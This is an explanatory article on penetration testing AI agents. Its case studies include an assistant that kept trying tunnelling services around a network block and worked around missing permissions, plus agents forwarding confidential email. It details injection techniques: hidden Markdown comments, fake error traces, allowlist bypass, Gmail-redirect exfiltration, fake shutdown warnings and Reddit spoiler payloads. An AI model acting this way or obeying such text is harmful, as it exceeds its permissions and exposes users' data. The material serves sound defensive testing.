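# Penetration Testing of AI Agents: Black-Box Probing, Source Review and Validation Against the Production Model

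## What is tested when an AI agent is penetration tested

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as email, a browser or a shell, that acts on a user's behalf. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, within an agreed scope, that ends in a report of what the attackers achieved. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) described the practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) long before AI agents existed, and most of its advice still applies. The new difficulty is that nobody can determine the language model's behaviour by reading its code, and the model receives both instructions and data as ordinary text.

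### A support agent and its parts

In an invented example, an online furniture shop runs an agent that reads customers' messages, searches the order database and sends replies. A customer logs in and asks where her sofa is. The shop's application code assembles one long text: a system prompt (the shop's standing instructions), any notes the agent saved from the customer's earlier contacts, and the new message. The code sends this text to the model, which runs on an outside provider's servers. The model returns a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The code runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then writes an answer, which the code emails to the customer.

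The model only produces text, and the application code turns some of that text into actions on the database or the mail server. So the shop can put a restriction in either the model's instructions or the code.

Testers look for trust boundaries, the places where data controlled by a less trusted party enters a more powerful part of the system. The customer's message crosses one, as does every database field a customer can fill in, such as a delivery note. The agent's saved notes (its memory) also cross one if a customer's words can end up in them. The outgoing email crosses a boundary in the other direction because it carries data out of the shop. The agent surface consists of the inputs an attacker can influence and the tools, memory and output channels the agent can use.

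Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent and tells it, for example, to ignore its rules and list somebody else's orders. An indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads. The attacker might put instructions in an order's delivery note and wait until a shop employee asks the agent to summarise the week's late deliveries. The employee may never see the note. If the agent follows the instructions, it acts with the employee's access, which is probably wider than a customer's.

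Web programmers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, for years. A website pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and the database runs that text as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model has no equally strict separation, because it receives the system prompt, the message and the delivery note as one sequence of text. Labels mark off the parts, but only training makes the model treat them differently.

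### What counts as a penetration test

Scarfone and colleagues define testing as exercising a system under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. In a penetration test, assessors copy real attackers to find ways around a system's defences. Most penetration tests, they add, look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. In the furniture shop, a delivery note that the agent obeys may be only a nuisance, and a search tool that returns anybody's order may do no harm for years, but an attacker who combines the two can cause a data breach.

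A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, used to compare models. The comparison is useful only if the tasks stay the same. A penetration test instead examines one company's system, and the tester chooses each new task based on the agent's earlier responses.

Developers also test models for harmful answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. In those tests the failure is the text itself, whereas in a penetration test it is a leaked record or an email that nobody authorised. An agent that refuses every dangerous question can still send one customer's address to another. A security practitioner who blogs as devansh acknowledges in *AI pentest scoping playbook* that safety and security differ, but wants the same engagement to cover bias, deception and harmful content, partly because of the legal risk. A company can buy both kinds of test together, but it would be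 better to record the results separately, since a biased answer and a leaked database harm different people and need different repairs.

### What testers can learn from each kind of access

Suppose the shop hires testers and gives them only what any customer has, an account and the support form. This is black-box probing, which means testing through the interfaces an outsider has, without source code or internal documents. A successful attack shows that an outsider could do the same today, but testers learn much less from a failed one. If the agent declines to list another customer's orders, they cannot tell whether the search tool would have blocked the request, whether a filter caught the wording, or whether the model declined this time but would comply on the next attempt.

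In source review, the testers read the shop's code, prompts and configuration to find weaknesses and the paths that reach them. They may need only minutes to notice that the search function accepts any order number without checking whose order it is. They then know what would happen if the model requested the wrong order, whatever wording led it to do so, but they can't tell from the files how often it would. As devansh points out, customers of a hosted model cannot inspect its weights or training process, so even a reviewer with everything the shop has cannot look inside the least predictable component.

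Scarfone and colleagues noted similar limits in conventional software. They regard code review as usually more efficient and cheaper than black-box testing for finding defects in a company's own applications, but reviewers miss defects in the interfaces between components and problems caused by configuration at installation. Many testers therefore combine the two approaches in gray box testing.

Live validation means running attacks against the production model to see whether a defence holds. The production model is the model version that serves customers, with its system prompt, filters, tools and settings. Testers need access to this configuration and permission to attack it, but not necessarily the source code. Because a model can respond differently to the same text, they repeat each attack and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This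 rate applies to the configuration they attacked and can change if the model changes.

### Controls in code and controls in the model

How much a company needs each method depends on the kind of controls that block an attacker. A deterministic control is a restriction that ordinary code enforces, whatever the model outputs. For example, the shop's search function could take the customer's identity from the login session and return only that customer's orders. Its mail function could send replies only to the address on the customer's account and discard any other address the model supplies. Reviewers can check both restrictions by reading the code, then confirm them without the model by calling each function with a forbidden request in a software test.

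A model-dependent control works only if a model behaves as intended. Examples are a line in the system prompt that tells the agent to ignore commands in delivery notes, and a second model that flags suspected injections in incoming text, even if system diagrams show that model as a separate component, like a firewall. A reviewer cannot tell from source code whether either control will stop a given attack, but can see whether the filter runs on delivery notes or only on messages, which black-box testers might take days to work out.

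A deterministic restriction can still be the wrong one. In the earlier example of the employee who asks about late deliveries, the search function correctly returns every customer's orders because the session belongs to an employee, so the first control above does not help. The attacker is also a customer with an account, so an email to the attacker's registered address satisfies the second control. Both controls work as written, and customer data still leaks. The shop would need a stricter rule, such as one that lets an email to a customer draw only on that customer's records. Each function looks fine when read alone, so a reviewer has to follow the attack from the delivery note to the mailbox to find the gap.

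### Staging environments and production models

A staging environment is a separate copy of a product that a company uses for testing. Tests on staging can still test the production model. For example, the shop's staging copy may use invented customer data and a dummy mail server but send its requests to the same model version, with the same system prompt and filters, as the public site. The shop can then learn a good deal about production from injection tests on that copy. It learns much less if staging uses an older or cheaper model, although a permission check missing from shared code is missing in both places.

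Scarfone and colleagues give good reasons for not testing the live system. An attack might knock out the service or expose personal data, and testing a copy with false data avoids both risks. They also warn that copies usually differ from the original, so testers who rely on one can miss vulnerabilities.

A test on the production site can also differ from the conditions a real attacker would face. Testers who send hundreds of hostile messages will set off filters and rate limits, so the shop may exempt their accounts to let the work continue. Scarfone and colleagues describe a similar option for network tests, in which administrators set intrusion detection systems to ignore traffic from the testers' addresses. Exempting testers is a sensible way to find flaws behind a filter, but an attack that succeeds with the filter off does not show that the same text would get through with it on. Administrators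 may also tighten their settings during an assessment and loosen them afterwards, which makes the system look more secure than it is.

Testers therefore can't rely on the environment's name to identify what they tested. They need to record the model version, system prompt, filters, tools and settings they attacked, and check them again before they finish. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, the company may update its services periodically and must notify customers of updates that materially reduce functionality, but customers may not be told about other changes.

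### An engagement from permission to retest

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery because each success gives them more to explore. For the furniture shop, planning begins with written permission. This is usually a signed document, called the rules of engagement, that authorises testers to do things company policy otherwise forbids.

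The shop cannot grant all of that permission by itself. When part of a system sits on somebody else's network, the owner of that network usually has to consent in writing too, and a hosted model raises the same issue. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations" for its services. The clause has no exception for authorised tests, and OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks the agreement. It is debatable whether an injection aimed at the shop's own system prompt would count as a bypass. The shop should ask OpenAI first, since a suspension could take down the account its support desk runs on. Anthropic's usage policy is more explicit, banning attacks on computer systems but exempting lawful security testing that the system's owner has authorised. Users whose work falls under Anthropic's real-time cyber safeguards can apply for adjusted access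 through a Cyber Verification Program.

Next the two sides agree on the scope, which sets what the testers may attack, what they must leave alone, and when they stop. A conventional scope lists network addresses. For AI systems, devansh proposes dozens of questions, including whether testers may query the model directly or only through the application, whether they may plant documents in the collection it searches, and whether the agent has persistent memory. If testers aren't allowed to try an attack path, it stays in the product but won't appear in the results. devansh also warns against testing only single messages, because attackers can condition a model gradually over many turns.

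The testers then need accounts and fake data to target. Scarfone and colleagues advise giving each assessor a separate account, which the company disables or deletes afterwards. For the shop's agent, the testers can invent two customers, put a unique string of characters in the second customer's address, and attack from the first customer's account. If the string appears in a reply, they have proved a leak without accessing a real person's data.

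Testers map an agent before seriously attacking it, much as they look for open ports and running services on a network. They list every field whose contents might reach the model, such as a message, attachment, customer name or delivery note, and every tool and channel through which the agent might send something out. If they have the source code, they can take the list of tools from the definitions. Otherwise they have to infer the tools from the agent's behaviour, and they should be wary of the model's own description of its tools, which may be wrong.

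The testers usually start with simple attacks. They put an instruction in a message, then in a delivery note, then spread one over several turns, and they revise the wording after each refusal. An attack developed this way against the particular model or defence under test is called an adaptive attack. Scarfone and colleagues recommend logging the time, tool and commands of every test. For an agent test, the log also needs the full text sent to the model, the model version and the tool calls it returned, or nobody can repeat the result.

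The testers then confirm the impact. An agent that writes "I have sent you the customer's records" may have sent nothing, and the model may have made up a plausible address in its reply. If the planted string appears in the reply, the agent has leaked real data. The database log and the receiving mailbox show which actions the code carried out.

Cleanup matters more than it does on an ordinary website, because an injection left in a delivery note or in the agent's memory can keep working after the test and affect real customers. The testers therefore remove the planted text, close the accounts and destroy the data they collected, as the rules of engagement require. They tell the shop about critical weaknesses immediately and put the rest in the report. Each finding records one weakness with its evidence, severity and remediation status, meaning what the shop has done about it and how someone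 checked.

After the shop makes its fixes, the testers retest the agent. Scarfone and colleagues hold that a test team can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. That rule is sound for a missing permission check but too weak for a control that depends on a model, because a filter that has learned to catch one sentence may let a paraphrase through. A retest of an agent should therefore include the original attack and variants of it.

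### Coverage lists and what a tick is worth

Two public lists can help testers avoid overlooking kinds of attack. One is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit security community, which drew it from real incidents, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Its entries, as indexed in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, include agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, unexpected code execution and insecure communication between agents. The other is the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, produced with OWASP's AI Exchange. It gives practical tests under 12 threat categories, including authorisation and control hijacking, goal manipulation and supply chain attacks. In the furniture shop, testers using either list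 would check the saved notes, which they might forget if they thought only about the message box. They could skip the entries on communication between agents, since the shop has only one agent.

A tick beside "goal hijack" means that somebody tried something under that heading. They may have pasted in one sentence, or a specialist may have spent two weeks rewriting the attack after every refusal. PyRIT, for example, is an open-source Microsoft tool that sends hostile prompts to a model and scores the replies. The sample code in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) includes a test bank with two categories and a single one-line prompt in each, so anyone who ran it unchanged could tick both boxes within a minute.

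PyRIT also tests only part of an agent. It evaluates the text the model writes and cannot detect which tools the agent then calls. The roles and permissions in its tests exist only in the conversation, and no system enforces them. The sample output has "yes" under "vulnerability found" for a request for root access, which is full control of a computer, but this may mean only that the model agreed to the request, with no change in its real access. The "no" on the next line, for a different category, may mean only that one prompt failed once. The Alliance rates PyRIT's support for prompt-level tests of agents at 80%, and its support for checking what the whole system does at 40%. Judging how hard a category was to break requires knowing the number of attempts, the changes the testers made between them and the tool calls that followed.

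## Three tests of agent products, with and without source code

In 2025, researchers at IBM Research ran penetration tests on two proprietary agent products and published the results in May 2026. Earlier research had mostly dealt with open-source agents, and they wanted to know whether commercial products, which developers write under stricter coding standards and formal review, had the same weaknesses. Both products let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and an open connection to the outside network. In a third test, described in July 2026, a law firm's testers took over a consumer assistant using only its chat window.

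### A GitHub assistant and a false error trace

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories and report bugs in posts called issues. One of the two products was an assistant that worked on these issues in two stages, so a mistake the model made in the first could carry over into the second. The developers used open models, which anyone can download, and hosted them themselves, so no outside provider could change the model during the test.

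The IBM team had the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and an isolated pre-production copy of the product to attack. The two likely attackers of an assistant like this are a stranger and a customer. The stranger can open an issue in a public repository but then has to wait for the assistant to pick it up, whereas the customer can start the assistant directly and try again after each failure.

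One attack began with text hidden in an issue. Users write issues in Markdown, a simple formatting language that allows comments that don't appear on the finished page. A person reading the page sees an ordinary bug report, but a model that receives the raw text also gets the comments.

The attack also relied on a fake error trace. An error trace is the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes, and programmers often include one in a bug report. The agent treated the fake trace as real. Developers may find this harder to prevent than an agent obeying a line such as "ignore your instructions", because an agent that rejected every error trace would be poor at fixing bugs.

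The agent was supposed to run only commands on an approved list, or allowlist, but some of those commands could start other programs, as many ordinary tools can. For example, the standard Unix program `find` can run a second program on each file it finds, and a check of only the first program's name will let the second one through. The testers used this gap to run their own code inside the product's environment, and from there they could reach the repositories stored in it.

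A reviewer can see some of these steps in the source code, while others depend on what the model does.

| Step | What the code can show | What only a running model can show |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an issue | Whether the model receives the raw text, including comments | Whether the model acts on the hidden part, and how often |
| False error trace | Whether any code checks the trace against a real crash | Whether the model believes it |
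| Approved command that starts another program | Which approved commands can do this | Whether the model will request one in the necessary form |
| Code execution | Which account runs the command, and with what privileges | Nothing further |
| Access to stored repositories | Which files that account can read | Nothing further |

A reviewer could have reported the faulty allowlist, the excessive privileges and the exposed repositories without running the agent. The developers should have fixed all three even if false traces rarely worked on the model. But they might have replied that no sensible model would request such a command because of a bug report, and the reviewer would have needed the live attack to show otherwise.

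The IBM researchers say that access to the source code sped up their work but was not required. This is plausible, because testers without the code could ask the agent to run commands one at a time, note which ones the product blocked, and slowly reconstruct the allowlist. But the researchers had the code from the start, and a second team without it might have taken a week longer or missed the attack altogether.

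### A debug interface that bypassed the model

The other product was a platform where customers build their own agents. It had a debug interface that ran code without sending anything to the model. Programmers use such interfaces to check that a tool works without waiting for a model to call it.

A model may refuse to run a harmful script, but this path bypassed the model, so it would have made no difference if the model had refused every malicious request or if the developers had replaced it with a better one. The testers also had little reason to measure an attack success rate, since an interface that executes one script will also execute others.

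Platforms often run customers' code in containers, which are walled-off environments with their own files and limited rights. This isolation should have limited the damage, but here it was weak, and code could read files freely and contact outside servers. An attacker in that position can search for passwords or private data and send them out. They can also open a reverse shell, a connection from inside the system that gives them a command line on it.

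Codewall, a security start-up, claims to have found a similar contrast at Jack & Jill, a London recruiting platform with two AI voice agents. According to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter*, Codewall's autonomous agent first gained administrator rights over a company's account through four flaws in the surrounding web application, including a test login with a fixed code and a missing check on users' roles. It then spoke to one of the voice agents over 28 rounds, with increasingly aggressive attempts at manipulation, but the guardrails held. Jack & Jill patched the flaws. The details come only from Codewall, and nobody had published an independent check when The Decoder reported them.

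### Why the developers' safeguards failed

The developers of the IBM-tested products had assumed that user approval, pattern matching and their existing monitoring would protect them.

User approval means that a person confirms an action before the agent carries it out. When a bug report contains instructions in a comment that the page doesn't display, the model reads them but the approver doesn't. The approver sees only the visible report and a plausible next step, and can't tell that the step came from the comment. Showing approvers the raw text would help. Showing them the exact command would also help, but only if they can tell what it does. Someone who recognises a file-search command may approve it without noticing that it starts a second program.

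Pattern matching has a related weakness. A filter compares a command or text with forms its programmers anticipated, and an attacker can usually find another form with the same effect. A longer list of forbidden patterns would have stopped the command the testers used, but to close the gap, the developers would have had to remove every approved command that can start other programs, or make sure that whatever those commands started could do no harm.

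The monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service, so the systems detected no suspicious external address. The companies had previously used the same environments to host ordinary applications and had logging in place to detect unusual behaviour. Ordinary applications offer a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent writes and runs new code in response to outside text. The IBM researchers compare such an agent to an insider whom an attacker can control.

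The logs were also incomplete. Many agent frameworks record the model's cycle of written thoughts, requested actions and observations, but the companies did not always keep these records. Conventional logs showed what the agent had done to files and servers, but not the text that led to those actions. The companies also rarely blocked an action before it took effect, because they didn't want to slow the agent down.

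The IBM researchers recommend sandboxing, finer access control, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logging. Sandboxing means running the agent's code in an environment that restricts what it can access. They advise companies to treat all such code as untrusted, run it under an account with few rights, block outbound connections except to approved addresses, and remove unnecessary tools and sensitive files from the container before it starts. In the GitHub attack, these measures would have applied after the allowlist had failed and the testers were running their own code.

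They consider a fixed role insufficient for controlling an agent's access. A role such as "code assistant" might let the agent read repositories in general, which is far more than it needs for one bug. They suggest deciding each request from its context, including who the user is, who owns the repository and how sensitive the data is. The operating system should enforce further limits, so that they hold even when the agent follows malicious instructions.

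The researchers also advise checking inputs for injection patterns and hidden instructions. This may catch careless attackers, but it has the same weakness as the pattern matching that had just failed, so a company with limited time should probably start with the sandbox. The researchers doubt that ordinary developers can become experts in these defenses. They want the research community to supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call in their code.

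NVIDIA's internal attack team reached similar conclusions from other products. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the team assessed multiple agents over six months, and that those it could exploit typically had the same faults. Too many people could use them, they had tools that ran arbitrary code, their outbound connections were left open, and they could see passwords or keys in plain text. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test, which suggests adding a simple check on who may send messages before any more complex defence. NVIDIA recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, alongside a competing tool, but the agreement with IBM's results makes it less likely that the IBM researchers just happened to test two bad products.

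### A consumer assistant taken over through its chat window

In July 2026, Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, carried an account of a test by ZwillGen, a law firm specialising in privacy, cybersecurity and technology. ZwillGen tested a consumer assistant of the kind that companies market for everyday personal, business and household tasks, using only the chat interface that any customer has.

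The testers asked the agent to run commands on its underlying machine, and it did. When it lacked administrative permissions, it looked for ways to work without them. When the network blocked one route to the outside, it tried several tunnelling services, which carry a blocked connection inside permitted traffic. The testers had not told it to try each one. They gained an interactive terminal in the agent's cloud container and could obtain root rights there.

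The testers then found that the agent's identity and safety rules were defined in ordinary text files, which the agent's own account could edit. After they removed the rules, the agent became more willing to help plan attacks. It scanned the surrounding network and its own file system for weaknesses, installed the software it needed for this, and wrote a multi-step plan for attacking its own environment. The testers also collected internal credentials, service tokens and private keys.

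The testers had begun without any internal documents, but by this point they were reading the product's configuration. If an agent has a shell, a successful black-box attack can give testers part of the access that a source reviewer starts with. For example, the container may hold the safety rules but not the code that decides which container each customer uses.

The result is also narrower than the full root-level compromise of the assistant's backend environment that the firm describes, according to Mondaq. The terminal was in the agent's private container, and root rights in a container do not automatically give control of the host machine or of other customers' containers. The testers did not carry out the plan the agent had written, reasoning that its willingness to write one was the finding. They also had the agent write an email with a hidden injection, designed to take over a second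 user's agent and spread from one agent to the next. The firm calls this a proof of concept but does not describe a second agent reading the message and obeying it. The testers could have checked whether one would by opening a second account.

ZwillGen has a commercial interest in the subject. It bought a smaller firm, Luminos.Law, in a deal that closed on 31 December 2024, and made it the firm's AI Division. IAPP's *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law* reports that the purchase allowed ZwillGen to offer bias testing and red teaming (testing by simulated attack). A ZwillGen affiliate has also invested in LuminosAI, which sells an automated tool for testing agents. The article in which ZwillGen tells companies their usual tests are "dramatically insufficient" is therefore also an advertisement. The firm has a reason to choose its most alarming case and describe it in strong terms, though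 the account may still be true.

Outsiders can't check it either way, because the account names no product, model, client or individual tester. It also doesn't give the number of attempts, so the agent may have searched for a way around the network block every time or only once in twenty. Some of this secrecy is normal in this business. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* page offers clients "privileged and confidential" assessments, and lawyers generally cannot publish privileged material without the client's consent.

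ZwillGen has since rewritten the article on its own website. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), first published on 16 July and updated on 28 August, now describes patterns across several assessments and no longer mentions the root access, the edited safety files or the self-spreading email. The firm gives no reason for the change. A client may have objected, or the firm may have decided that it had claimed too much.

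The new version does explain the method better. The testers give the agent an objective, leave out part of how to reach it, block some of the obvious steps and watch whether it stops, asks or looks for another way. The new version also adds that user approval may not be reliable, because an agent can split a serious action into small steps that each look harmless to the person approving them.

Such claims are easier to assess when the target is named. Shortly before the Jack & Jill case, Codewall said that its agent had broken into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, and could read and change a database of 46.5 million messages. McKinsey acknowledged the flaw and fixed it within a day, but said its forensic investigation had found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data without permission. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst quoted by The Decoder, considered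 the attack technically plausible but thought Codewall had overstated what it demonstrated. Readers therefore know that the flaw was real and which part of the claim is disputed. For the consumer assistant, they have only ZwillGen's account, although writable safety rules and an unrestricted shell are believable faults given what IBM and NVIDIA found elsewhere.

### What each kind of access found and missed

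The source code let the IBM team go straight to the approved commands that started other programs. ZwillGen's testers had no code, but they saw how persistently an agent would work around obstacles, which they could not have learned by reading files. Neither group tested the same product with and without source code, so their results may differ because of the products rather than the access.

OpenClaw allows a somewhat closer comparison. It is an open-source personal assistant used through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The IBM researchers examined its code and design as of February 2026 to see whether agent security had improved since their earlier tests. They found many defences, including allowlists for users and tools, and containers for running commands. But the main session ran outside a sandbox by default, with the same rights as the computer's user, and the agent could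 alter its own code and settings. An indirect injection could therefore make it switch off its own security features. The researchers call this a theoretical possibility, because one can tell from the code that nothing would prevent the change, but not whether a model would make it.

They also found a problem that an automated audit may miss. OpenClaw's rules apply at several levels, such as a single tool or a whole session, and complicated precedence rules determine which one takes effect. A user can write a valid rule that permits more than she intended, and an audit program has no record of her intention to check the rule against.

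In another test, *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six running OpenClaw agents, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*. The agents had email accounts, a shell and lasting memory, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers placed an invented social security number and bank details in one agent's inbox. When an unauthorised person asked for the social security number, the agent refused. When the same person asked it to forward the whole email, the agent sent everything. Reading the code would have shown that the agent could forward email to anyone, but is unlikely to have shown that it would refuse to disclose the number and then forward an email containing it.

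The same researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner by changing a display name on the chat service Discord. The agent noticed in the existing channel that the permanent user ID didn't match, but accepted the false name in a new private channel. Discovering this inconsistency required live testing, although a few lines of code that compare the ID every time would fix it.

Outside testers can sometimes find gaps in the code too. Rein Security examined a large retailer's shopping assistant through its public mobile app. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the researchers decrypted the traffic between the app and the retailer's servers and concluded that the chat box had a stricter filter than the ordinary search field, so an attacker could use the search field instead. A reviewer with the source code could have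 compared the two paths directly. Rein does not name the retailer, and its stated aim was to show that products that filter only a model's inputs and outputs are inadequate.

The IBM results for the GitHub assistant apply to a pre-production copy running the models it used in 2025, and the researchers report no comparison with other models. A newer model might disregard the false error trace, or it might be better at finding an approved command that starts another program. *Agents of Chaos* used two named models, so another team could try to repeat it, which isn't possible for ZwillGen's test because its model is unnamed.

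*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) describes an experiment that compares models by running the same 13 attacks on each one in two frameworks for building agents, AutoGen and CrewAI. Before attacking, the testers made ordinary authorised requests to confirm that the agents worked, because a broken agent wouldn't leak anything either. The developers of the GitHub assistant would need a similar experiment to learn whether a different model resists the hidden text. The developers of the agent-building platform would be wasting their time on one until they had closed the debug interface, which runs the attacker's code whichever model they choose.

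## Perplexity's Comet browser: audited, patched and retested

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. A security firm attacked it before launch, and at least four other teams reported weaknesses in it over the following months. Some of these testers retested it after Perplexity made changes, and they published the dates, so outsiders can see what happened to a finding after it was reported.

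The agent sits in a sidebar and can read the open page and the browsing history, and operate the browser much as a person would. It works inside the user's logged-in sessions. Websites recognise a returning user by cookies, small pieces of data the browser sends with each request, so when the agent opens Gmail it gets that user's inbox. Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan and made it free on 2 October, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

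### A map of two trust zones

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes an April 2025 audit that Perplexity commissioned. The testers began with a threat model, a map of who controls each part of a system and where data moves between the parts. They divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions.

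The agent's tools could move data between the zones. The URL-fetching tool could bring a third party's web page into a session on Perplexity's servers. The browser control tool could send the agent's decisions back to the user's computer, and the history search tool could send records of the user's browsing to Perplexity.

An attacker who wants somebody's email needs a way to get instructions to the agent, a way to reach the mailbox and a way to get its contents out. The tools for fetching and browsing could do all three, because they opened both the attacker's pages and Gmail, and because a request for a web address can carry data in the address. The testers could therefore choose a target before they wrote any injection. Every exploit started with the user asking for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and aimed to send the user's emails to the attacker's server. The testers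 then had to find text that would make the model carry out the steps in between.

The auditors found four attack techniques, which often worked better in combination. Summarisation instructions look like guidance on summarising the page, the task the user has just set. Fake security mechanisms present the attacker's steps as a security check, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs. Fake system instructions imitate the format of messages from the agent's developers, and fake user requests imitate a message from the user.

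### From a summary request to a stolen inbox

The simplest exploit used only summarisation instructions. A user opens the attacker's page and asks the agent to summarise it. The page contains instructions to fetch its content in three numbered fragments and combine them. When the agent requests the first fragment, the attacker's server redirects the browser to Gmail. The user is already logged in there, so Gmail returns the user's messages and the agent treats them as the first fragment. The agent fetches the other two, then follows the instructions for combining them by opening an address on the attacker's site that includes the fragments' text. The attacker's server extracts the emails from that address.

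The agent reads Gmail with the user's access and then sends the text to the attacker, so the attacker doesn't need a flaw in Gmail or a stolen password. Browsers' same-origin policy stops code on one website from reading the pages of another, but it doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker's page never reads Gmail itself.

A source reviewer could have found most of this route. The code would show whether the fetching tool followed redirects to another site, whether it sent the user's cookies, and whether the agent could open an address containing text from a page it had read elsewhere. But the reviewer could only have guessed whether the story about fragments would work on the model. Perplexity could have closed the route in code, for example by fetching pages for summaries without the user's cookies, though the agent could then no longer summarise pages that require a login.

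The other exploits also targeted Gmail but used different pretexts. One page required the agent to pass an abuse check by copying all the text from a "detection page", which redirected to Gmail. The page included a threat of a 24-hour lockout and a promise that the site would discard the data. Another had the agent submit the emails to a supposed security validator, which rated them "safe" with 98% confidence while the attacker kept the data.

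The most elaborate exploit used two pages. The first contained a fake user message in which the supposed user apologised for asking about the wrong page, directed the agent to another one, and authorised it to share personal information with the attacker's site. The instructions on the second page relied on that permission. Testers who had tried the second page alone might have seen the agent refuse and moved on.

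### An exploit that depended on its typing errors

One version of the fragments exploit added a fake system warning that the agent would be shut down for poor performance unless it completed the task. Trail of Bits had accidentally misspelt several words in the warning. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it, so they concluded that the exploit depended on the errors.

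A reviewer with the full source code would have had no reason to expect the model to trust misspelled text more than correctly spelled text. The testers found the effect only because somebody made typing mistakes, and they do not explain it.

One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist that type of attack. If the testers had spelled the warning correctly from the start, the agent would have rejected it, and they might have recorded that Comet could handle fake system warnings, even though a misspelled one would have worked.

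Trail of Bits does not report how many times it ran each version, so chance may explain some of the difference. If the misspelt warning worked half the time and the correct one a fifth of the time, two or three runs of each could make the first look reliable and the second harmless. Filtering out fake warnings would have fixed little anyway, since the plain fragments exploit worked without one.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Trail of Bits do not describe the changes or report a retest. They refer readers to a Perplexity blog post and research paper for the company's response, but the paper presents a general defence and appeared in November 2025, four months after launch. They also advise companies to build a library of injection techniques and test their products against it regularly, which would at least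 reveal when an old attack starts working again.

### Brave's report and its retests

Brave, which makes a competing browser, examined Comet for comparison while developing a similar agent. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack that begins with a comment on Reddit, where anyone can post. The attacker puts instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. A user then opens the discussion and presses Comet's button to summarise the page.

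The agent reads the concealed text, opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address. It then starts a new login at a version of Perplexity's web address with an extra dot at the end. Browsers treat this as a different site, so the user's existing login doesn't apply there. Perplexity emails a one-time password to the user. The agent reads it in Gmail and posts the email address and password as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker can collect them and take over the account. The attacker needs only a Reddit account to do this.

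Chaikin and Sahib blame Comet for passing part of a webpage to the model without separating it from the user's request. Comet is not open source, so they inferred this from its behaviour.

Brave reported the weakness on 25 July 2025, sixteen days after the launch. On 27 July Perplexity acknowledged it and installed a first fix. Brave tested again the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication, and on 13 August its final test suggested that the patch worked. Brave published on 20 August. In a later update, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that they had reported it again.

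Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land. This statement and Brave's update can both be true, since the comment Brave wrote may have stopped working while a different one still worked. A customer who read only the statement would probably have assumed summarising Reddit pages was safe again.

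In both the April audit's attacks and Brave's, a user asks for a summary and private text from Gmail reaches an attacker. The public record does not show whether the two sets of findings shared a cause, so it is unclear whether the fixes after the audit had failed. Perplexity may have blocked the auditors' particular stories without fixing the underlying weakness, or it may have repaired the handling of redirects, which Brave's attack did not use. A change of model or prompt between April and July could also have undone a fix that once worked. Choosing between these explanations would require a list of the changes and the results of a retest on the version that Perplexity launched, and Trail of Bits include neither in their account.

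### Three levels of retest

After a fix, testers can run the original payload (the text that carries the attacker's instructions), variants of it, or other attacks of the same class.

| Retest | What the testers change | Example based on Brave's attack | What they learn if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payload | Nothing | The same Reddit comment and the same summary button | The fix stops this text, at least in the runs they made |
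| Variants | Wording, spelling, language or position on the page | A reworded comment, or one in plain view | The fix covers more than the text the developers saw |
| Class of attack | The way in, the data taken or the way out | A calendar invitation that makes the agent send out a private file | None of the routes they tried works |

A retest should start with the original payload because it takes little effort to run, and if it still works, the fix has failed and no variants are needed. It is also the easiest retest to pass. If Perplexity had blocked only the web address with the extra dot, Brave's comment would no longer have produced a one-time password. That would have been worth doing, but the attacker could then have asked for something else in the mailbox. Chaikin and Sahib do not say which texts they used on 28 July and 13 August, so readers cannot tell how far the apparently successful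 test went beyond the original.

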